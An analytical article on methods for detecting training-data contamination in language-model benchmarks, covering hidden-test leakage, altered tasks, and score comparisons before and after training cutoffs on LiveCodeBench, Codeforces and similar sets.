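The hidden tests themselves can also leak. Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker studied Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents. According to Qin and colleagues, the study found that the model treated rules that appear only in the hidden tests as part of its instructions in 23.3% of attempts, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did.

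Qin and colleagues repeated the study with one attempt per task. They found apparent hidden rules in K3.1 Pro's reasoning on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for K3. When they prompted the models to list their instructions, the counts rose to 34 of 66 for K3.1 Pro and 6 of 66 for K3. One task asked for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach without specifying how high or low each voice could go. K3.1 Pro listed the ranges that the hidden tests check for all four voices.

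Vocal ranges are fairly standard, so a model that knows music might guess them, and the language model that did the counting might have misjudged some tasks. The six tasks counted for K3 give some idea of how often such guesses or errors occur, and they are too few to account for K3.1 Pro's 34.

### Altered tasks

Another approach is to change a task slightly and see whether the model adapts. If the bank account starts with a balance of 10 instead of zero, the puzzle is no harder, but a model that reproduces the original loop will start the total at zero, and its code will wrongly return True for `[-5]`.

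MaxxBench, which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo introduced in October 2026, applies this idea to DeepSWE. DeepSWE's tasks were written from scratch, as *TestJack* notes, so the project histories contain no old fixes for a model to memorize. MaxxBench changes the requirements or the starting code in 89 of these tasks, for example by requiring lowercase filenames, and updates the reference solutions and tests to match.

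Qin and colleagues ran two models on both versions of the 89 tasks with the same harness.

| | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 75.8% | 83.8% |
| Altered tasks | 62.5% | 68.0% |
| Fall in points | 13.3 | 15.8 |

The falls are unlikely to be due to chance. If the two versions were unrelated sets of 89 tasks with one attempt each, the standard error of the difference would be 6 to 7 points, so the falls would be about 2 and 2.5 standard errors. The actual standard error should be smaller, because the versions are closely related and each model had several attempts per task.

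But the altered tasks may simply be harder. An additional requirement is one more thing to get wrong, and a rewritten description or test can introduce new faults. Updating the reference solutions shows that the altered tasks are solvable, but not that they are as easy as the originals. As a control, human programmers or a model with a training cutoff before DeepSWE's release could attempt both versions. If their scores also fell by about 15 points, difficulty would explain the result. Qin and colleagues include no such comparison. Their two models' scores fell by similar amounts, as one would expect if the altered tasks were harder for everyone.

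Looking at how a model fails can help to settle the question. If a model given the altered bank puzzle still starts from zero, it is solving the old puzzle, and greater difficulty doesn't explain that. Schaeffer and Räuker's study includes a test of this kind. When they edited a task file to contradict a rule from the hidden tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro kept applying the old rule. This is better evidence of memorization than a fall in the average score. (Researchers have also rewritten LiveCodeBench tasks to test for memorization.)

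### High scores that don't carry over

If a model does well on one benchmark but poorly on another that tests similar skills, the high score may come from contamination or narrow training. Jain and colleagues compared models' scores on HumanEval+ with their scores on LiveCodeBench's easy tasks. They used LiveCodeBench problems published between September 2023 and May 2024 to avoid contamination in the DeepSeek models.

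The smallest instruction-trained DeepSeek Coder model, a 2023 model with 1.3 billion parameters, scored 60 on HumanEval+ but 26 on the easy LiveCodeBench tasks. It ranked above Command R+, a model nearly 100 times its size, on HumanEval+ but did much worse than it on LiveCodeBench. The 6.7-billion-parameter version and another small model, CodeQwen, beat Claude 3 Sonnet on HumanEval+ but trailed it by more than 20 points on LiveCodeBench.

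LiveCodeBench's tasks are harder and more varied, so a lower score there isn't suspicious by itself. But difficulty alone would affect all models, and only some scored much higher on HumanEval+. These were mostly open models with additional training on example tasks, while base models and closed commercial models had similar scores on both benchmarks. The base versions of the open models didn't show the same gap, so it probably arose during the additional training. Jain and colleagues interpret it as overfitting to HumanEval, whose short, self-contained problems are easy to imitate. The comparison can't show whether the training examples contained HumanEval tasks or only resembled them.

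A similar comparison from 2026 is harder to interpret. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on SWE-Bench Pro and zero on DeepSWE, and suggests that easier and possibly contaminated benchmarks had inflated the scores of some mid-tier models. But DeepSWE is also much harder. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved only 70% of its tasks, and many others scored below 20%. A smaller model could score zero on DeepSWE even if contamination had not raised its SWE-Bench Pro score.

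## Scores on problems published before and after the training cutoff

A model can't have trained on a contest problem published after its training cutoff. If it solves far fewer of these problems than earlier ones, contamination is a likely reason. This comparison, called a date split, requires neither the training data nor the model's token probabilities, so researchers can use it on commercial models.

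### How a date split works

1. Date each task by the contest in which it first appeared.
2. Find the model's training cutoff. If the developer hasn't published one, use the model's release date.
3. Run the model on tasks from both sides of that date, with the same prompt, harness and sampling settings.
4. Compare the two scores, preferably within each level of difficulty, since the mix of tasks may have changed.

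The comparison needs tasks published both before and after a model's training cutoff. HumanEval's 164 tasks came out together, so they all fall on the same side of any given model's cutoff. Contest sites are more useful because they have added new problems steadily for years.

Using the release date in step 2 keeps problems the model could have trained on out of the later group, but it makes contamination harder to detect. Suppose a model's training data ends in June, its developer releases it at the end of December, and it solves 60% of the problems it could have seen and 30% of the rest. If the earlier group consists of that year's problems, half of them are new to the model, and it scores 45% on that group. The drop between the groups is then 15 points instead of 30. The score on the later group is still 30%, so the release date works better for getting a fair score than for detecting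 contamination.

### GPT-4 on easy Codeforces problems

The best-known early comparison of scores before and after a training cutoff used only twenty problems. *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, an article in the AI Snake Oil newsletter, describes the test, which the programmer Horace He posted on Twitter in March 2023. GPT-4, whose cutoff was September 2021, solved ten out of ten easy Codeforces problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. The sample is small, but if the date made no difference, the probability that all ten successes would fall among the older problems would be 1 in 184,756.

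The article also reports a test on easy problems from different times in 2021. GPT-4 regularly solved those from before September 5 and none from after September 12. The article doesn't give the number of problems tried, so the result is hard to weigh, but problems published so close together are unlikely to differ much in other ways. GPT-4 could also produce a link to the right contest from a problem's title alone. It had therefore memorized something about these problems, though not necessarily their solutions.

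OpenAI's published Codeforces rating of 392 for GPT-4 doesn't have this flaw. According to AI Snake Oil, OpenAI tested GPT-4 on recent problems, and the model did very poorly.

### Thousands of problems as a natural experiment

Roberts, Thakur and colleagues did the same on a much larger scale in *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?*, first titled *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023). They treated the cutoff as a natural experiment, in which an outside event, rather than the researchers, divides the cases into groups.

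The study covered five models. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and Meta's Code Llama solved fewer than 1% of even the older Codeforces problems, a rate too low to show a drop on newer ones. The results therefore come from GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Google's Code Bison. For the two GPT models, the Codeforces set had 6,693 problems from before September 2021 and 1,378 from after it, up to June 2023. Each model wrote one program per problem.

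GPT-4's pass rate fell from 37% before the cutoff to 16% after it, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's fell from 27% to 13%. Roberts and colleagues define the pass rate as the share of a problem's tests that the program passes, so these figures are higher than the share of problems solved. They also left out tests that Codeforces truncates, which removes many long inputs and lets slow programs pass. On one newer problem, rated 2000, GPT-4's program checks every pair of positions in a list, yet it passed all the remaining tests. Both choices apply to old and new problems alike, so they don't explain the fall.

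#### Problems that appear often on GitHub

A lower average could have several causes, so Roberts and colleagues looked for a more specific sign of contamination. If a model learned solutions from public code, it should do better on problems that appear there often, but only on problems from before its cutoff. To measure this, they counted how often public GitHub repositories mention each problem's name or number. They then fitted this equation, with separate coefficients for problems before and after the cutoff:

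log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ × log(difficulty) + b₂ × log(GitHub mentions)

Here p is the chance of passing a test, and p / (1 − p) is the odds of passing. The coefficient b₂ is easier to read as an odds ratio, e raised to the power b₂, which is the factor by which the odds change when the number of mentions is multiplied by about 2.7. A ratio of 1 means mentions make no difference. The table gives the ratios with their 95% intervals.

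| Model and problems | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Codeforces | 1.044 (1.038–1.050) | 1.000 (0.986–1.014) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, Codeforces | 1.023 (1.017–1.030) | 1.014 (0.998–1.030) |
| Code Bison, Codeforces | 1.033 (1.027–1.040) | 1.023 (0.978–1.071) |
| GPT-4, Project Euler | 1.476 (1.127–1.947) | No problems solved |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, Project Euler | 1.274 (0.954–1.714) | No problems solved |

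GPT-4's Codeforces results match the prediction. It does better on problems with more mentions if they were published before the cutoff, but mentions make no difference for later problems, and the confidence intervals for the two periods don't overlap. For GPT-3.5-Turbo and Code Bison the intervals do overlap, so the relationship may not have changed. Only 217 problems fall after Code Bison's cutoff, because Roberts and colleagues assumed it was February 2023. The intervals for all three models are probably too narrow, because the regression counts every test as a separate trial even though tests for the same problem tend to pass or fail together.

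Even for GPT-4, GitHub mentions have only a small effect on Codeforces results. Ten times as many mentions raise the odds of passing by about 10%, which would lift a pass rate of 37% to about 39%, a small change compared with the fall of 21 points. GitHub mentions are at best a rough measure of exposure, since contestants post solutions in many other places. Another of the study's tests fits the contamination account less well, because mentions made no difference on either side of the cutoff when the models had to give a problem's title from its number.

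The regression also indicates where GPT-4's pass rate fell most. The rates below, for a problem mentioned 100 times on GitHub, are calculated from the published coefficients.

| Codeforces rating | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 75% | 47% |
| 1500 | 39% | 25% |
| 2500 | 15% | 13% |

GPT-4's score drops most on the easiest problems and very little on hard ones, where it passed few tests even when the problems were old. The 47% for new easy problems includes credit for partly correct programs, so it doesn't contradict Horace He's zero out of ten.

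Roberts and colleagues report no significant change in the mix of difficulty levels after the cutoff. However, they seem to have run the test on shares instead of counts, which makes a difference almost impossible to detect. Scaled to 1,378 problems, their test statistic of 0.073 would be about 100, which is highly significant. The regression adjusts for difficulty, unlike the raw fall from 37% to 16%.

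#### Project Euler

Project Euler is a website of mathematical puzzles that people usually solve by writing a program. The answer is normally a single number, and Roberts and colleagues asked the models for that number without any code. Many of the puzzles take a long calculation, so a correct answer without one suggests recall. None of the models solved any of the 73 puzzles published after September 2021. The results are therefore good evidence of memorization, but they don't measure how well the models write programs.

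OpenAI has acknowledged that GPT-4's training included a small amount of data from after the cutoff. If that data contained any of the later problems, the effect of contamination would be larger than the measured fall in scores.

### ChatGPT on LeetCode

Liu, Le-Cong and colleagues broke down their 2023 LeetCode results by task date. ChatGPT, which had a September 2021 training cutoff, solved more than half of the hard tasks from before June 2021 but only about a tenth of the later ones. Its success rate fell much less on easy tasks. Most of the 2,033 tasks date from before 2021, so ChatGPT's overall pass@1 mainly measures its performance on tasks it could have trained on.

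GPT-4 showed the reverse pattern on Codeforces, where its scores fell most on the easiest problems. One plausible explanation is that contamination helps most with tasks a model can recall but couldn't solve unaided. ChatGPT could solve most easy LeetCode tasks without having seen them. The hardest Codeforces problems may have been too difficult for GPT-4 even when solutions were in its training data.

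The drop in ChatGPT's score on hard tasks also comes slightly before the training cutoff. It appears in the period that begins in June 2021, three months before the September cutoff, so that period includes some tasks ChatGPT could have seen. Solutions to those tasks had little time to spread online before the cutoff, which may be why the tasks did little to raise the score.

#### What Cliff's delta measures

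Liu, Le-Cong and colleagues summarized the effect of date with Cliff's delta, a single number calculated by pairing every program that passed with every program that failed. Delta is the share of pairs in which the passing program's task is older, minus the share in which it is newer.

Suppose three programs passed, on tasks from 2018, 2019 and 2021, and two failed, on tasks from 2020 and 2022. Pairing each passing program with each failing one gives six pairs. The passing program has the older task in five pairs and the newer task in the other, so delta is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Delta would be 1 if every passing program had an older task than every failing one, and 0 if neither group tended to have older tasks.

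ChatGPT's delta was 0.511 in Python and 0.446 in Java. Liu, Le-Cong and colleagues call this a large effect, although by a common rule of thumb only values above 0.474 are large. In both languages, programs that passed clearly tended to be for older tasks. But delta doesn't measure how far the pass rate fell, and these values combine all three levels of difficulty. They would also be positive if LeetCode's newer tasks were simply harder.

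### LiveCodeBench's moving windows

A single date split becomes outdated as soon as a model with a later training cutoff comes out. Jain and colleagues designed LiveCodeBench so that anyone can repeat the comparison. Users choose a window of contest dates with a slider on the benchmark's website, which then shows each model's score for that window and blurs the models that may be contaminated.

The sharpest fall was in the 33-billion-parameter base version of DeepSeek Coder. Its pass@1 fell from about 60% on LeetCode problems published in May 2023 to about zero on those published in September 2023, just after the August date that Jain and colleagues use as its cutoff. Each month had fewer than 20 LeetCode problems, but a fall that large is well beyond the noise of such a small sample. DeepSeek's researchers had also noticed that models scored higher on the July and August contests, and they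 acknowledged that LeetCode problems might have leaked into the training data.

Codestral, a code model from the French company Mistral, scored 36.5% on problems from May 2023 to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones. With about 40 problems a month across all three contest sites, the drop is only about two standard errors, so it is much weaker evidence. GPT-4o's scores on LeetCode problems also fell after its cutoff, which the paper gives as October 2023 in some places and November in others. Jain and colleagues saw similar patterns when models had to repair a faulty program or predict a program's output.

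The paper's result for Claude 3 Sonnet isn't usable, because the paper contradicts itself. It reports a fall in scores after April 2024 in one place and after April 2023 in another, and elsewhere it lists the model among those with no significant variation. The 2023 date can't be right, since the benchmark has no problems from before May 2023. The model was released in March 2024, so April 2024 can't be the training cutoff of that version.

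#### Different results for different contest sites

Scores fell mainly on LeetCode problems. On AtCoder problems, every model's scores stayed fairly steady from month to month. The models may have trained on many LeetCode solutions but few AtCoder ones, though Jain and colleagues don't test this explanation.

A score that combines the sites can therefore hide much of the effect of a leak from one of them. LeetCode supplied 235 of the 511 problems used for code generation, so if a model's score fell by 20 points on LeetCode and stayed the same elsewhere, its combined score would fall by only about 9 points.

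Jain and colleagues list GPT-4 Turbo's cutoff as April 2023, so every problem in the benchmark was new to it, and its scores didn't vary much with the problems' publication dates. If later problems had been much harder in general, its scores should have fallen too.

#### Choosing a window for several models

A fair comparison between models must use only problems published after the latest training cutoff among them. For their main results, Jain and colleagues used problems from September 2023 onward, which left 349 of the 511. That date works for the DeepSeek models, but it still includes about two months of problems from before GPT-4o's cutoff and five months from before Codestral's. Starting after all three cutoffs would mean using problems from February 2024 onward, of which there are only about 150. As newer models are added to the comparison, the number of usable problems will keep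 shrinking unless the benchmark adds new ones at least as fast as the later cutoffs rule out old ones.

### Date splits for the models of 2025 and 2026

Developers currently test models on LiveCodeBench problems that are no longer new. The 2026 reports on IQuest-Coder-V1 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 both use release 6, whose newest problems date from April 2025.

None of the windows in Release 6, which range from 175 problems to more than 1,000, protects against contamination for the newest models. Every problem is about a year or more older than the 2026 cutoffs of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, so scoring these models only on problems from 2025 doesn't help. A date split for them needs problems published after their cutoffs. The windows can still be used for models with cutoffs in 2024 or earlier.

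#### InteractBench's test by year

*InteractBench*, a set of 322 interactive problems, includes a recent test for contamination by date on six model configurations: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 in its reasoning mode, and two Qwen3 models. For each year, the researchers averaged each model's pass@1 over all problems from that year onward. The averages changed gradually as the starting year moved forward, with no sharp fall for any model.

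This is weaker evidence than a split at each model's own cutoff, because averaging over all later years makes a drop in the score look smaller. Suppose a benchmark has 50 problems for each year from 2021 to 2025, and a model with a cutoff at the end of June 2025 solves 60% of the problems from before the cutoff and 30% of those from after it.

| Problems included | Average score |
|---|---|
| 2021 onward | 57.0% |
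| 2022 onward | 56.3% |
| 2023 onward | 55.0% |
| 2024 onward | 52.5% |
| 2025 only | 45.0% |

The model solves half as large a share of the problems published after the cutoff as of those published before it. The curve still falls only gently until the last year and never drops below 45%, because many of the older problems stay in the average at every step and the last year includes problems from both sides of the cutoff.

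Some of the models also scored so low that their scores could not drop much further. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 16% of the InteractBench problems overall, and the two Qwen3 models solved about 10% each. The test is more informative for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which solved 54% and 55%. The researchers conclude only that no single sharp boundary in time drives the scores, and their curves support that. They plan to update the benchmark twice a year, which would supply new problems for comparing each model's scores before and after its cutoff.

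#### What a split for a current model could detect

Enough time has passed since some of the newest models' training cutoffs to compare their scores on problems published before and after. If contests kept supplying problems at LiveCodeBench's earlier rate of 40 a month, about 200 would appear between Claude Fable 5.1's June cutoff and the end of November 2026. The model scored 90.5% on the old collection of about 1,000 problems. Its score on the new ones would have to be about 5 points lower for the difference to exceed two standard errors.

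A smaller effect could easily go unnoticed. Scores on hard problems have more room to fall, but if these problems make up a quarter of the new set, there would be only about 50 of them. A model that solves 60% of the old hard problems would then have to score about 15 points lower on the new ones for the fall to be noticeable.

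## Whether a drop after the cutoff proves contamination

A model's score can fall after its training cutoff by far more than chance allows, even if none of the earlier tasks leaked. To conclude from the fall that they did, one has to assume that:

1. the model never saw the later tasks,
2. the earlier and later tasks are equally hard,
3. the tests are equally strict for both groups, and
4. nothing else that affects the score changed around the cutoff.

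If all four assumptions are true, the drop measures how much the model gained from recalling leaked tasks. The first is often false, but that mostly makes the drop understate the gain. The other three matter more, because if any of them is false, the score can drop even for a model that saw no leaked tasks.

### Were the later tasks really unseen?

Developers publish cutoffs to warn users where a model's knowledge becomes unreliable, not to separate training data from test data. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) note that a stated cutoff may cover only the initial training, while user feedback collected later can contain newer information. Their example is the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, with a documented cutoff of October 2023. It did not identify a meeting when they asked when Biden met Xi in 2023, but when they told it that its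 cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, November 15, which became public only on November 8. They concede that this could be a guess, because the press was already discussing a visit in October.

The true cutoff can also be earlier than the stated one. *ViAdminShift* (2026), a test of whether models know about Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, cites evidence that this is common. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a benchmark for estimating cutoffs, puts Llama 3.3's at October 2023, while *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2026) uses December 2023.

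A task written after the cutoff may still repeat an older problem. For example, a 2026 contest could include a task to check whether a truck's fuel tank ever runs dry on a given route, which is the bank puzzle with different details.

All these errors make the two groups more alike. Suppose a model solves 60% of the tasks it has seen and 40% of new ones. If it has also seen a fifth of the later group, it scores 44% there, so its score falls by 16 points instead of 20. The fall also shrinks if the true cutoff is earlier than the stated one, or if researchers use the release date instead. A wrong date can therefore hide contamination, but it can't by itself make an uncontaminated model's score fall. Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff. Developers now release models sooner after the cutoff, so this increasingly amounts to using the release date.

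### Are newer tasks harder?

Scores can drop after the cutoff because the later tasks are harder or because the earlier ones leaked into the training data, and the scores alone can't show which. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) reports that an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved a fairly steady share of repository tasks from each quarter between early 2024 and early 2025, and concludes that newer tasks are no harder. That follows only if leaks didn't raise the scores on the older tasks. Contamination studies instead assume that difficulty is stable, and use the drop to detect leaks.

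*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) proves a general version of this. If a model solves 60% of the tasks from before the cutoff and researchers have only its scores, the leak could account for anything from none of those 60 points to all of them. Testing the model on more tasks doesn't narrow the range. Researchers need evidence besides the scores to tell how well the model would have done without the leak.

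There is little direct evidence on whether problems became harder after the cutoff. Roberts and colleagues found no significant change in the mix of Codeforces problems, but their test was unlikely to have detected one. The ratings in *LiveCodeBench Pro* should adjust for harder problems because they take human results into account, yet they fell sharply on recent contests. The rating of o4-mini-high fell from above 2300 to around 1900, and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost nearly 600 points in a few rounds. Contamination would explain these drops, but *LiveCodeBench Pro* also suggests that the style of the contests may have changed. If contests moved toward problems that are harder for models than for people, a rating based on human results wouldn't correct for it. Chance could also account for some of the drop, because a few rounds contain few problems.

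*AlgoBench* (2026) offers a better check because it includes altered versions of its problems.

| GPT-4o's pass@1 | Problems from 2020 | Problems from 2024 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 82.4% | 63.8% | 18.6 points |
| Altered versions | 44.2% | 40.7% | 3.5 points |

The second row comes from subtracting the published gaps between original and altered problems. If the newer problems were simply harder, scores on the altered versions should have fallen about as much as scores on the originals. They barely fell, so most of the drop on the originals probably has another cause, such as recall. This assumes that the alterations made old and new problems equally harder.

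In *AlgoBench*, the gap between GPT-4o's scores on original and altered problems is still 23.1 points for problems from 2024, after the model's training cutoff. Most of that gap must come from the altered versions being harder. The gap is 15.1 points larger for problems from 2020, and only this difference suggests memorization. *AlgoBench* treats the whole gap as a possible effect of memorization, which overstates how much memorization could explain.

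#### Comparing within difficulty labels

Comparing tasks of the same difficulty removes the effect of a changing mix of easy and hard tasks, but only if the difficulty labels mean the same thing every year. Hadhoud and colleagues rank the problems within each contest by how many teams solved them and divide them into thirds, so the labels stay the same even if a whole contest is harder than the last one. An uncontaminated model might solve 90%, 60% and 30% of the three groups in an old contest and 80%, 45% and 15% in a harder new one. Its score would fall at every level of difficulty, which could easily be mistaken for strong evidence of contamination.

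Codeforces ratings are relative too. If contestants improve over the years, an equally hard problem gets a lower rating, so a new problem rated 1500 is harder than an old one rated 1500.

### Are the tests equally strict?

Suppose a model writes correct programs for half of the older tasks and half of the newer ones, and the tests never reject a correct program. If the tests for the older tasks accept 20% of wrong programs and those for the newer tasks accept 5%, the measured score falls from 60% to 52.5% solely because the tests improved.

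Roberts and colleagues used Codeforces data in which the tests changed over time. The median input in the public examples grew from 18 characters before September 2021 to 38 afterwards, but in the hidden tests it grew only from 21 to 27. After the cutoff, models unexpectedly passed a larger share of the hidden tests than of the examples, which are supposed to be simple. The researchers suspect that the newer hidden tests were easier than the examples because their inputs were shorter. Length is a crude measure of difficulty, but a pass rate that counts individual tests will change if the tests become easier or harder.

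LiveCodeBench takes only some of its tests from the contest sites, so if the number of problems from each site changes over time, the average test suite can also become more or less strict.

### What else could have changed

A model can do worse on later questions because its knowledge is out of date, even if no answers leaked into its training data. Zhang and Stadie asked five leading models to forecast real events that were decided at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none of them could have memorized an outcome. They then split each model's questions by date. Four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, a pattern that could be mistaken for contamination in a simple before-and-after comparison. Zhang and Stadie suggest that a model knows most about the period around its cutoff, and that this knowledge becomes less useful as time passes. When they restricted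 all five models to the same few months, the differences were no longer significant.

Programming puzzles depend much less on current events, so this effect should be smaller for them. But the kinds of problem popular in contests change over time, and a model may be better at those that were popular when it was trained.

#### LeetCode and AtCoder

On LiveCodeBench, scores fell after the cutoff on LeetCode problems but stayed fairly level on AtCoder problems. Several explanations predict different patterns.

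| Explanation | What should happen |
|---|---|
| LeetCode solutions leaked | LeetCode scores fall, at each model's own cutoff |
| LeetCode's contests became harder | LeetCode scores fall, at the same time for every model |
| The tests written for LeetCode problems became stricter | LeetCode scores fall, at the same time for every model |
| The prompt or harness changed | Scores fall on both sites |

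The steady AtCoder scores are evidence against the last explanation but not the two before it. Different people set the problems on the two sites, so AtCoder scores can't show whether LeetCode's problems became harder. The timing of the drops is more informative, because those that Jain and colleagues report for DeepSeek's model, GPT-4o and Codestral came months apart, each close to the cutoff date they use for that model. Harder problems or stricter tests wouldn't produce that pattern. Still, each two-month window contains only about 40 LeetCode problems, so it is hard to tell exactly when a drop began.

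Similar scores on AtCoder problems from before and after the cutoff also don't show that the older problems were absent from the training data. The newer problems may have been slightly easier, which would hide a drop, or the models may have seen solutions to the older ones without remembering them well enough to use.

### Rewriting the questions

The strongest challenge to splitting test questions by date comes from Zhang and colleagues, who changed the wording of questions while keeping their source and date. They collected 20,277 mathematics and physics papers posted on arXiv, an online archive, between May 2023 and June 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote questions from their theorems, each with one definite answer that takes more than five steps to reach. After automatic filtering and human checks, 1,643 questions from 1,098 papers remained.

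Eight models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Meta answered the questions. Their cutoffs ranged from October 2023 to January 2025. On average, accuracy was 2.19 percentage points higher on questions from after the cutoff, with a 95% interval from 0.61 to 3.78. All eight models scored higher on the later physics questions. Six did in mathematics, while Llama 3.3 fell by 5.2 points and o3-mini by 3.5. The interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the 16 results as independent although they come from the same two sets of questions. The researchers can't fully explain the rise, but they suggest newer papers may contain more trivial results. If so, easier questions could have offset a small drop in accuracy.

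They also made fill-in-the-blank questions from the abstracts of 400 of the papers, with five blanks in each, and from the papers in RealMath, an earlier benchmark.

| Model | Source of the abstracts | Before cutoff | After cutoff | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | The 400 papers | 49.70% | 49.00% | −0.70 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | The 400 papers | 40.00% | 37.70% | −2.30 |
| Llama 4 Scout | The 400 papers | 34.20% | 32.70% | −1.50 |
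| GPT-4o mini | RealMath | 33.86% | 30.03% | −3.83 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | RealMath | 48.14% | 42.89% | −5.25 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | RealMath | 45.07% | 41.53% | −3.54 |

All six models did worse after the cutoff, but the first three drops are weak evidence. With about 2,000 blanks, the standard error of each difference is at least 2 points, so none of the three is clearly different from zero. When the researchers instead graded the answers with BLEU, which measures word overlap, Llama 4 Scout scored slightly higher after the cutoff.

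#### LiveCodeBench in new words

For programming, Zhang and colleagues had o4-mini rewrite the 400 problems in LiveCodeBench's first release, which date from May 2023 to March 2024. It changed the names, setting and test values, but was instructed to keep the algorithm and difficulty the same. For example, a problem about brackets might use square brackets instead of round ones. When they tested GPT-4o and GPT-4, the clear drop in scores after the cutoff disappeared on the rewritten problems.

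The paper shows this result only as a graph and doesn't give numbers for the size of either fall. GPT-4o's result is more useful than GPT-4's, because early versions of GPT-4 had a cutoff of September 2021, before any LiveCodeBench problem existed, so a leak before the cutoff couldn't explain a fall in their scores. The three examples the paper uses to illustrate rewriting are famous LeetCode exercises from long before 2023, such as finding two numbers with a given sum, so they can't be typical of the contest problems in the experiment.

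Rewriting had a less consistent effect on multiple-choice questions about events listed on Wikipedia. GPT-3.5 Turbo's drop shrank from 2.65 points to 0.62, and GPT-4 went from a drop of 1.04 points to a rise of 2.81. GPT-4o mini still dropped by 4.99 points, compared with 7.59 before rewriting.

#### Why a flat curve doesn't clear a model

Suppose a model scores 60% on older LiveCodeBench problems and 40% on newer ones. The effect of rewriting the problems on its scores depends on why it did worse on the newer ones.

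| | Older problems | Newer problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 60% | 40% |
| Rewritten, if the model had been recalling solutions | 40% | 40% |
| Rewritten, if the newer problems are harder | 60% | 40% |

In the second row, the curve is flat even though the model trained on the older problems, because that training doesn't help it solve them in their new form. The absence of a drop is therefore weak evidence that the training data was clean, and Zhang and colleagues explicitly don't claim that the data was clean.

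The LiveCodeBench result in the table also supports the view that contamination caused the original drop. If the newer problems had needed harder algorithms, the drop should have remained after a rewrite that preserved the algorithms, but it did not. The experiment therefore gives much more reason to doubt that a flat curve rules out contamination than to doubt that a drop is a warning sign of it.

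For a more direct look at recall, the researchers used OLMo 2, a model with public training data, and 40 papers known to be in that data. They estimated which training documents had most influenced each answer, in a sample of 10,000. For fill-in-the-blank questions, the source paper ranked first 77.5% of the time and in the top three every time. For questions written by a model from the same papers, it ranked first 17.5% of the time and in the top three 25% of the time. The exposure was identical in both cases, but the model-written questions made much less use of it. (A missing phrase from an abstract is bound to resemble the abstract, which accounts for some of the contrast.)

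Rewriting a question can also change its difficulty. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared scores on original and paraphrased questions from HellaSwag, a test in which models choose the most sensible ending to a passage. Even uncontaminated models scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases. Paraphrasing also can't rule out recall if a model has trained on the paraphrases.

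### Comparing two models on the same tasks

A second model with a different cutoff can help separate exposure from difficulty. In this made-up example, model A's cutoff falls between the two groups of tasks, and model B's comes after both.

| | Earlier tasks | Later tasks | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Model B | 62% | 54% | 8 points |

Model B could have seen both groups of tasks, so its fall of 8 points suggests that the later tasks are harder or have stricter tests. Model A fell by 20 points on the same tasks. The additional 12 points are the estimated effect of A's exposure to the earlier tasks. This method is called difference in differences.

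The 12-point estimate assumes that harder tasks lower both models' scores by the same number of points, which is more plausible when the models start from similar scores, as here. If model B had solved only 5% of the earlier tasks, its score couldn't have fallen by 8 points, and almost all of A's fall would look like exposure. The estimate also assumes that B had the same exposure to both groups of tasks. If solutions to the later tasks had less time to spread before B's cutoff, some of B's fall comes from weaker recall, and 12 points is too low. Finally, A's cutoff must be correct, and both models need the same prompts and tests.

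A model whose cutoff precedes both groups could serve as B instead. It would certainly be clean, but also older and usually weaker. Xiao and Cheng had this problem when they grouped models by cutoff on benchmarks outside programming. In a dataset of 12 models, 9 of 11 benchmarks had no clean model. In another with 69 models, the few clean ones were so weak that the estimated effect of exposure on one mathematics benchmark was positive or negative depending on the averaging method.

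#### Results on LiveCodeBench

Zhang and Stadie applied the method to GPT-4o, with a cutoff of October 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a cutoff of April 2024. They compared each model's pass@1 on problems from the 160 days before an assumed cutoff with its pass@1 on problems from the 160 days after. They then adjusted each model's fall by subtracting the average fall of Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, which they treat as having cutoffs later than all the problems. They repeated the calculation at dates other than the model's cutoff, where there should be no extra fall.

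| Assumed cutoff | GPT-4o, extra fall in points | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, extra fall in points |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | **9.0** | 1.7 |
| April 2024 | −5.0 | **9.5** |
| May 2024 | −4.8 | 6.9 |
| July 2024 | −5.6 | −1.4 |
| September 2024 | −0.6 | −1.9 |
| December 2024 | −2.9 | 12.8 |

Only the two figures in bold, at the models' real cutoffs, are statistically significant. The 12.8 is mostly noise because few problems remained after that date. When problems are compared within the same difficulty label, GPT-4o's extra fall is almost unchanged at 8.9 points, while Claude's shrinks to 7.9 and narrowly misses significance. At least for GPT-4o, the extra fall is much better evidence of contamination than a fall in one model's score alone.

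The size of GPT-4o's extra fall depends on the reference model. It is 9.4 points against Gemini alone and 8.6 against DeepSeek-R1 alone. Zhang and colleagues list DeepSeek-R1's cutoff as October 2023, the same as GPT-4o's. If they are right, R1 may have lost the benefit of leaks at the same time, and the 8.6-point estimate would be too low. Using the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which is clean on the whole benchmark, gives a much larger estimate of 14.5 to 16.8 points. Zhang and Stadie reject that estimate because GPT-4's scores didn't follow GPT-4o's closely enough over time.

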